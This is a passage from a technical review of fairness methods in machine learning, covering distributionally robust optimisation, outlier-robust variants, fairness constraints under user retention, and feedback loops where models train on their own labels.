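until it reaches 1. With α = 0.1 and the smaller radius of 9, an overall error rate of 5% gives a worst case of 70%, although a group with 10% of the people could have an error rate of at most 50%. From an overall error rate of 10% upwards the bound is 100%, which says nothing. To certify the 30% limit in the example for Proposition 4, where a group had to keep 70% of its users, the overall error rate would have to be below 1%. In the two-group simulation, errors of about 20% left the guarantee empty with α = 0.2, and the groups stayed in balance anyway.

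The formula rises with e, so the classifier with the fewest errors overall also has the lowest worst-case error rate, which is the first theorem of Hu and colleagues. A developer who compares classifiers by their worst-case error rate will therefore choose the same one as a developer who uses ERM.

Developers train with a smoother loss, which creates a different problem. The bound applies to any set of people who make up at least a share α of the users, including the people the classifier gets wrong if there are enough of them. With the logistic loss, each misclassified person has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so any classifier with an error rate of α or more has a DRO risk of at least ln 2. A model that gives everyone a 50% probability has a loss of exactly ln 2 for every person, and so the same DRO risk. If no available classifier has an error rate below α, DRO can do no better than that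 useless model. On COMPAS, where ordinary classifiers err on about 30% of people, protecting a group of 10% in this way would mean predicting 50% for everyone. The two-group simulation avoided this because Hashimoto and colleagues constrained the length of the weight vector to 1, which ruled out a model with all weights at zero.

Hu and colleagues observed such flat models in experiments that used the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of closeness instead. They trained linear models with ERM and with DRO on 50 random train–test splits of each dataset. The table shows the average error rate in percent, with its standard deviation in brackets, and the average logistic loss on the test set. It includes the four tasks on which DRO was much less steady than ERM, and two on which it was equally steady.

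| Task | Error, ERM | Error, DRO | Loss, ERM | Loss, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 22.4 (0.7) | 26.7 (5.0) | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Fourclass | 24.0 (1.4) | 25.7 (2.6) | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Satellite images, two classes | 36.4 (0.3) | 44.2 (2.5) | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Letters, two classes | 17.5 (0.4) | 28.0 (5.4) | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Adult | 15.3 (0.2) | 15.4 (0.2) | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Odd and even digits | 13.3 (0.1) | 13.7 (0.1) | 0.31 | 0.68 |

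This is the most direct evidence on whether DRO makes a classifier depend more on its training sample. Both methods faced the same test noise, so the extra spread comes from training. On the four unstable tasks the DRO loss was 0.69, so nearly everyone had a score close to one half and a slight change in the weights could reverse many decisions. Results on the digits were stable despite almost the same loss, so scores near one half do not always make a model unstable. On eight of the twelve tasks, the two methods had almost equal standard deviations.

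In general, reweighting records is also likely to increase variance. A weighted average over N records is about as noisy as an unweighted one over N/E[w²] records, and the ball allows E[w²] to be as large as C². With the 27,100 training records of the stability experiment on Adult and α = 0.1, DRO may effectively learn from only 2,710 records. If E[w²] reached its limit, with C = 12.8, the number could fall to 166.

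Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy that requires more information, because the developer must sort the records into categories. The weights may differ between categories but not within them, so misclassified records can no longer be given extra weight as a separate group. For one choice of divergence, and when the allowed shift is small, the new worst-case risk equals the ordinary risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation of risk across categories, so it penalises unequal performance.

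### Telling a minority from bad data

Mislabelled records also have a high loss, so DRO cannot distinguish them from the records of badly served people. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any method could both protect unknown groups and resist such outliers.

Zhai and colleagues tested how outliers affect DRO on COMPAS. They removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training records in five rounds, each time training an ERM model and deleting the 200 records with the highest loss. DRO was less accurate than ERM on the original data, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. On the cleaned data it was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the cleaned labels, ERM got only slightly worse, but DRO got much worse and became unstable again. The cleaning also deletes people whom the model serves badly for reasons other than bad data, so we cannot tell from this experiment how many of the 1,000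 records were errors.

DORO discards a small fraction of the highest losses in each training batch and applies DRO to the rest. The table shows test accuracy in percent for the chi-squared versions, first for everyone and then for the worst-served group.

| Data | ERM | DRO | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 / 68.8 | 67.9 / 67.3 | 69.6 / 69.2 |
| CelebA, blond hair in photographs | 95.0 / 53.9 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 82.2 / 68.3 |
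| CivilComments, toxic comments | 92.0 / 64.6 | 90.1 / 65.6 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

On CelebA, DRO raised the worst group's accuracy by 14 points but lowered overall accuracy by 11. DORO's further gain was within the margin of error, but with a related objective that averages the loss over the worst-off share of records, it raised the worst group's accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2%. Training was also steadier with DORO than with DRO, though less steady than with ERM. The standard deviation of the worst group's accuracy from one epoch to the next was 8.6 points with ERM, 13.0 with DORO and 19.1 with DRO.

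DORO may discard records of the people it should protect. In the epoch comparison, it discarded 1% of each batch, enough to remove all of CelebA's smallest group, which makes up about 0.8% of the data. The DORO paper's guarantee for group risk is too loose to help here, because it includes a term 38 times the typical size of the loss.

*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) limits the reweighting instead. A second model sets each record's training weight from its features and label, and learns to give more weight where the classifier has high losses. In the experiments this second model is linear, so it can raise the weight of a whole region of the data but not of one odd record. The table shows the lowest area under the curve among the groups. One version of DRO sets η as Hashimoto and colleagues describe, and the other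 sets it for the best overall performance.

| Data | ERM | DRO, original η | DRO, tuned η | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school admission) | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

Adversarial reweighting beat DRO on all three datasets, but it beat ERM by at most 1.4 points and did worse than ERM on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that noisy labels explain the COMPAS result, and that race and sex are harder to infer from the other features there than on Adult. The method can only help groups that can be at least partly identified from the features and labels.

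They also randomly flipped labels in the Adult dataset, with α set to 0.2. DRO matched adversarial reweighting until the share of wrong labels passed 0.2, and then its performance dropped sharply. This fits the coin-flip argument, because once unavoidable mistakes make up more than a share α of the data, they form a large enough "group" for DRO to protect.

### When reweighting changes nothing

The coin-flip problem disappears if a model can fit every training record, as large neural networks often can, but then there may be no losses left to reweight. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) studied group DRO, which uses known group labels and minimises the highest average loss of any group. This failed when applied directly to a large network, because the network fitted every group's training data perfectly. The worst group's training loss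 was already close to zero, and the errors appeared only on new data. A stronger than usual penalty on squared weights, or stopping training early, raised accuracy for the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. Huang and Vishnoi use the same kind of penalty for stability.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a general version of this failure. When a linear model with more weights than training records is trained with the squared loss, each step adds multiples of the records' feature vectors to the weights. Changing the importance of a record changes only the multiples. For example, if there are two records, with features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and training starts from zero, the weights always have the form (a, b, b). Only one choice of a and b fits both records exactly, so every reweighting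 that fits the data ends at the same model. The proof for larger datasets follows the same argument.

For the logistic loss, the model's weights grow without limit but converge to the same direction as under ERM. The squared-loss result also holds for sufficiently wide neural networks, where a weight penalty makes little difference unless it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. This agrees with the results of Sagawa and Hashimoto. The theorems assume very long training and linear or extremely wide networks, so they do not rule out gains from early stopping. DRO with a fixed η behaves a little differently, because training stops as soon as every loss is below η, which can happen well before the model fits the data exactly.

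Zhai and colleagues suggest using more data, pretraining on large datasets, or changing the loss function. With one such loss, the penalty for a correct prediction falls more slowly as confidence grows. The weights given to the training records then do affect the final direction of a linear classifier.

### Recent evidence

Tan and colleagues compared tuned methods on seven image datasets, including group DRO trained with group labels, with five runs per dataset. Compared with a well-tuned ERM model, group DRO improved performance for both groups on one dataset, narrowed the gap at one group's expense on another, and lowered performance for both groups on the remaining five. On the validation data, it improved performance for both groups on two datasets and lowered it for both on only two, so some of its apparent gains did not carry over to new images.

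One reason for such failures may be the choice of groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained 306 models with several methods, including group DRO, on data with a misleading cue, comparable to a pacemaker that appears mostly in chest X-rays of ill patients. The cue matched the correct answer in 95% of one group's records and 80% of the other's. In the test data it matched only half the time, which made it useless. Reweighting only these two groups can move the match rate in training between 80% and 95% but never down to 50%, so the model keeps relying on the cue. Some choices of groups gave worse results than no correction. Alloula and colleagues conclude that a gap between two groups is not a sufficient reason to use those groups for the correction.

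Group labels are also expensive to collect. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that group DRO needs them for every training and validation record. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) avoids the need for group labels by learning a model that sorts people into groups, with a separate classifier for each group. The gap between its results and those from using the real groups is bounded by how much the learned groups differ from the real ones.

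Developers now also apply DRO to language models, where the groups are often kinds of problem or text. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and measured how often it solved problems in its worst group at the first attempt. The rate was 33.9% with ordinary training, 37.7% with a basic version of group DRO and 39.6% with a version that corrects for noisy estimates. The basic version concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while the corrected version spread it over about 24. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) still describes DRO as having the weakness that outliers dominate the worst case, and adds three fixes for instability to its own version.

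Even when DRO helps the worst-served group, the gap in acceptance rates may not shrink. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) reports experiments in which better worst-case performance did not improve parity, and others in which equalised odds improved as well. Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people DRO singles out may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

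Choosing α and deciding when to stop training are also hard without group labels. The DORO experiments by Zhai and colleagues used validation data with group labels for both. The best α on CelebA was about 0.25, although the smallest group's share was only 0.008, so the theory would have suggested a very different setting. They tried several ways of selecting a model without group labels, such as choosing the one with the lowest DRO-style loss, and found none of them satisfactory.

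## What other models and data say about the feedback loop

Creager and colleagues redraw the loop of Hashimoto and colleagues as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first changes the second. The arrows run from the mix of groups to the training data, the model, each group's risk and then the mix in the next round. No arrow runs from the model to the features of the people in a group, which amounts to assuming that a group can shrink but the model does not change its members' features. The graph also leaves out competing services.

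Overall accuracy can rise during the loop even if accuracy improves for neither group. Suppose the model is right about 95% of the majority throughout, while its accuracy on the minority falls from 80% to 70% and the minority's share falls from 30% to 10%. Overall accuracy then rises from 90.5% to 92.5%.

Creager and colleagues list possible changes to the graph, such as a different retention function or number of newcomers, but ran no experiments on it. Several other research groups have in effect tried such changes.

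### When a fairness constraint drives a group away

Zhang and colleagues keep the retention rule but let the service use a separate threshold for each group. Without a fairness constraint, the service would give each group its own best threshold regardless of group size, so there would be no loop. The constraint ties the two thresholds together, so the service has to compromise, and the larger group has more weight. As a group grows, both thresholds move towards what suits it and away from what suits the other group.

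They prove that this happens under three common constraints: the same threshold for everyone, equal false positive rates, and equal acceptance rates. The proof assumes that a group's retention falls as its error rate rises, and that the scores of positive and negative cases overlap in a regular way. The thresholds eventually settle, and each group then reaches its usual steady size, b/(1 − ν), where b is its number of newcomers per round and ν is its retention rate.

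In the main simulation, 60% of group A are positive cases, with scores around 20, and the rest have scores around 4. In group B, 40% are positive cases, with scores around 27, and the rest have scores around 8. Positive and negative cases are easier to tell apart in B. Retention is one minus the error rate. The table shows where the service settles if each group gains 1,000 newcomers per round. The figures come from solving the model with these settings and are approximate because they ignore the cut-off tails of the score distributions.

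| Rule for the thresholds | A's error rate | B's error rate | A's users | B's users | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own best threshold | 7.2% | 1.5% | 13,800 | 68,000 | 17% |
| Same threshold for both | 12.0% | 1.6% | 8,300 | 64,000 | 11% |
| Equal false positive rates | 11.6% | 1.7% | 8,600 | 58,000 | 13% |
| Equal acceptance rates | 20.7% | 1.5% | 4,800 | 68,000 | 7% |
| Equal error rates | 7.2% | 7.2% | 13,800 | 13,800 | 50% |

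Requiring equal acceptance rates does the most damage to A. A larger share of A qualifies than of B, so the service can equalise acceptance only by rejecting qualified members of A or accepting unqualified members of B. When the groups are the same size, it does some of both, and its error rate on A is about 16%. Once B is much larger, it equalises the rates almost entirely by rejecting qualified members of A.

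Equal error rates keep each group's share of users equal to its share of newcomers, which is how Zhang and colleagues define success. But A has the same threshold, error rate and number of users as it would with no constraint. The service equalises the error rates by choosing a bad threshold for B, and B loses four-fifths of its users. A regulator who looked only at shares would rate this row the best in the table, though nobody in A is better off than under separate thresholds.

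The general lesson that Zhang and colleagues draw is that a constraint preserves representation only if it equalises whatever makes people leave. They turn this into a method for choosing one. The developer writes down how each group's size depends on the decisions, finds the pairs of thresholds for which both sizes settle, and keeps the pairs whose ratio of sizes is closest to the ratio of newcomers. In one version the decisions also affect how many people join. If a share p of the potential newcomers join, the group settles at

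$$u=\frac{b\,p}{1-\nu}$$

A group with p = 0.9 and 50% retention then ends up as large as one with p = 0.6 and 67% retention, so a constraint on retention alone would be wrong.

The method needs a reliable account of why people leave. In another simulation, people reacted to the errors made on those with the same outcome as them, positive or negative, and none of the four constraints preserved the groups' shares. Zhang and colleagues leave measuring real departures to future work. Even their test on the Adult census data adds an assumed retention rule to a dataset that records no departures.

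One of their simulations links the feedback loop to the instability of classifiers across training samples. They compared a service that knows the true score distributions with one that learns them from its remaining users. The disparity grew more in the second case because the shrinking group supplied fewer records, so it suffered from a poorly estimated threshold as well as an unfavourable compromise.

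### When people change instead of leaving

A gap can also grow while the groups' sizes stay fixed. In an example from Jin and colleagues, scores in both the majority group (70%) and the minority group (30%) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and anyone with an original score of at least 0.5 is qualified. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming more qualified. When the threshold is θ, majority members add 0.2θ to their scores, and minority members, who have fewer resources, add 0.01θ.

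At θ = 0.5, the classifier correctly classifies 90% of the majority, because it wrongly accepts those who started between 0.4 and 0.5. It correctly classifies 99.5% of the minority. When the developer retrains for accuracy, the threshold rises to 0.625, which corrects for the majority's inflated scores and classifies everyone in that group correctly. Accuracy for the minority drops to 88%, because qualified people who started between 0.5 and about 0.62 can't raise their scores enough.

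In models like these, the next population depends on the previous one as well as on the model. Perdomo and colleagues' condition for retraining to converge, εβ/γ < 1, then becomes stricter:

$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right)<1$$

Here ε limits how strongly the next population reacts both to the model and to the previous population. Since β is never smaller than γ, convergence is guaranteed only if ε is below one half. A converged service may still be unfair, as the example shows.

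Jin and colleagues also warn that adding a fairness penalty or ordinary DRO to every round can stop retraining from converging. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that repeated DRO converges under a condition like Perdomo and colleagues', with an extra factor for how far the worst-case population moves when the real one does. The two results are compatible because the worst-case population can change abruptly when a different set of people becomes the worst served, which makes the extra factor large.

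Peet-Pare and colleagues tested repeated empirical risk minimisation (ERM) and repeated distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) on credit records, with simulated borrowers who adjusted their features to the latest model. DRO converged at every reaction strength where ERM did. They then tested both on synthetic data in which no single straight line suits both an 80% majority and a 20% minority. After 30 rounds with weak reactions, ERM correctly classified 89.3% of the majority and 54.0% of the minority, while DRO correctly classified 68.7% and 67.0%.

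DRO thus raised accuracy by 13 points for the minority and lowered it by 21 points for the majority. No one leaves in this simulation. If users left according to the retention rule in the table above, and 1,000 newcomers joined each group every round, ERM would settle at about 9,300 majority users and 2,200 minority users, and DRO at about 3,200 and 3,000. The minority would be larger under DRO, but the service would have little more than half as many users in total. A company paid per user would therefore have a reason to prefer ERM even if it understood the feedback loop.

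### When users can go elsewhere

Dean and colleagues model groups that divide their time among several services and shift it towards those that serve them better, while each service retrains on its current users. Total risk, the loss summed over all groups and services in proportion to time spent, never rises. It falls when a group moves time to a better service, with the models held fixed, and when a service retrains to lower its average loss, with its users held fixed. This argument fails for a single service whose dissatisfied users leave altogether, because their losses drop out of the sum.

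If the losses are convex, the market settles into a state where each group uses only one service. A group can stay split between two services only if both are ideal for it, and a tiny change in the losses would end the split.

However, total risk can settle at a bad level, as one of their constructions shows. Suppose two services serve three groups, which make up 45%, 45% and 10% of users and have ideal predictions of 0, 1 and 5. The loss is the squared distance from the ideal. In the best arrangement, one service predicts 0.5 for the two large groups and the other predicts 5 for the small one, giving a total risk of 0.225.

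But suppose the first service has only the first group and predicts 0, and the second has the other two and predicts their average, 1.73. The small group has a loss of 10.7 and would have 25 at the first service. The middle group has a loss of 0.53 and would have 1 at the first service. Both groups therefore stay, retraining changes nothing, and total risk remains at 1.31. The small group can choose between services, but both train mainly on data from other groups.

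Competition prevents amplification most reliably when there are enough services for the groups with conflicting needs. Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups and repeatedly split one service into two. Total risk fell as services were added, but some groups' risk rose after a split. In a second simulation, they used Californian census records on commuting times to estimate losses for six racial groups, the smallest of which made up 1.2% of the people. Three services ended up serving separate groups, but an assumed rule determined how the groups moved between services.

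### When models label their own training data

A feedback loop can also arise without users leaving, when a model learns from the outputs of an earlier one. For example, if people post photos tagged by a program, its next version may learn from those tags. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied this case in *Data Feedback Loops*. Each round adds *h* new records with human labels and *a* new records labelled by the latest model. The mix of people and photos stays the same, and only the labels can drift.

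They measure bias as the difference between the model's labels and human labels on some statistic, such as the share of photos that the model tags as showing women. Suppose each model adds at most δ to the bias of its training data. To see where the process ends, let x be the bias of the training data after many rounds:

1. The human-labelled records have no bias, and the model-labelled ones have a bias of x + δ.
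2. The training data stop changing when x equals the average over the new records, which is a(x + δ)/(h + a).
3. Solving this gives x = aδ/h, so the bias of the model is

$$x+\delta=\frac{h+a}{h}\,\delta$$

The final bias is at most 5δ if 80% of new records have model labels, and at most 2δ if half do. The bias stays bounded as long as new human labels keep arriving.

The size of the drift then depends on δ. If a set of photos of health workers shows two-thirds nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart, the most accurate classifier labels all of them nurses, so δ is a third. If 80% of the new labels come from this classifier, the share of nurses in the data climbs from 67% towards 93%. A classifier that labels a random two-thirds of the photos as nurses has a δ of zero and causes no drift.

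The drawback of the random classifier is that its decisions are arbitrary. Two such classifiers would agree about a given photo only 56% of the time, barely above the minimum self-consistency. Neural networks that fit their training records perfectly often behave like this, so their predictions for individuals are unstable even though the group statistic is stable. A majority vote over many such classifiers, the method Cooper and colleagues use, would move the predictions back towards labelling everyone a nurse. Voting could therefore speed up this kind of feedback loop if its decisions became training labels.

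Taori and Hashimoto trained real models through many simulated rounds, with these results:

| Task and statistic | First model | Last model | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images, share labelled "dog" (50% in the data), 80% model labels | about 50% | 0.8 points higher | 90 |
| Photos of activities, share labelled "female" (70% in the data), 80% model labels | 90% | 97% | 16 |
| The same photos, 50% model labels | 90% | 95% | 16 |
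| Text completion, quotation marks per text, sampled output | 0.4 | 0.6 | 13 |
| Text completion, quotation marks per text, most likely output | 2.5 | 5.7 | 13 |

The pattern fits the theory well. The image classifier had a tiny δ and hardly drifted, and its accuracy improved because it had more data. The model of activities added 20 points in its first round. Its labels soon became almost entirely female for activities that already had a female majority, and more male for activities with a male majority. Only the text model that always looked for the most likely output broke the bound.

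Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained chains of classifiers in which each one after the first learned only from its predecessor's labels. On two sets of coloured digits, where colour stood for the group, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations. On one set, the gaps between groups in acceptance rates and in error rates each grew by about 0.2. In another setting, each generation also learned from images from the previous generator. On a set of celebrity faces, the minority group's share of the generated images fell to zero.

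An auditor could easily miss all this. When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier against labels from its predecessor, accuracy was close to 100% and the gap in error rates was close to zero. A company that had replaced its human labels with model labels would see similar results in its own tests.

They also tried to account for departing users by making half of the training data real and resampling it to match the previous classifier's predictions for each group. For the chains of classifiers, this represents departure only loosely, because it changes how many people in a group have each label but not the group's total share. The real data slowed the decline considerably. Filling each batch as evenly as possible across groups and labels also reduced the gaps on the digits, but not on a set of faces from seven racial groups, because the first generator had produced too few images of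 six of them.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeated the experiment with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 27,752 short biographies from 28 professions, then for five rounds had it write new biographies and trained it on those. They tested it by having it pick the right profession for real biographies, and scored the gap between men and women in its rate of correct answers. When the model continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of real biographies, the score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the score rose to 18.8 in the second round but ended at 13.5, almost where it began.

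Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before general ability. Their first round supports this, because the gap grew in both versions while the score on a general knowledge test barely moved. The later rounds are less clear, because the largest jump in the first version's gap came in the fourth round, when the knowledge score had already dropped from 42 to 34. The results table gives one value per round and no spread across training seeds, and gaps of this kind can move by several points between seeds.

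### What researchers have measured on real users

In the experiments on model-labelled data, researchers trained real models on their predecessors' outputs, but they simulated the deployment. Nobody used the models between rounds, and the researchers chose how many labels each model contributed. There is some evidence that the problem occurs in practice. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google researchers began to watermark the output of their translation system because they worried that it would end up in their own training data.

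There is less evidence on whether users leave. Among retention studies, the closest to measuring users' reactions is still the autocomplete study by Hashimoto and colleagues, which asked crowd workers after one paid task whether they would keep using the system. Zhang and colleagues, Dean and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues all assume how users react. None of these studies followed a deployed system through the full loop, in which a group gets worse service, its members leave, the system is retrained on the remaining users, and service for the group gets worse still. Kehrenberg and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no dataset that tracks this loop.

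A company could not tell from its logs alone whether a model's errors drove a group of users away. Creager and colleagues explain that records collected under one decision rule give a biased picture of what another rule would have done. The group might also have left because of a price rise that hit it harder. To separate the two explanations, the company could randomly assign users to a better or worse version of the model and compare how many members of each group stayed. It could then train one model on everyone who started and another on those who remained, and test both on the same people.
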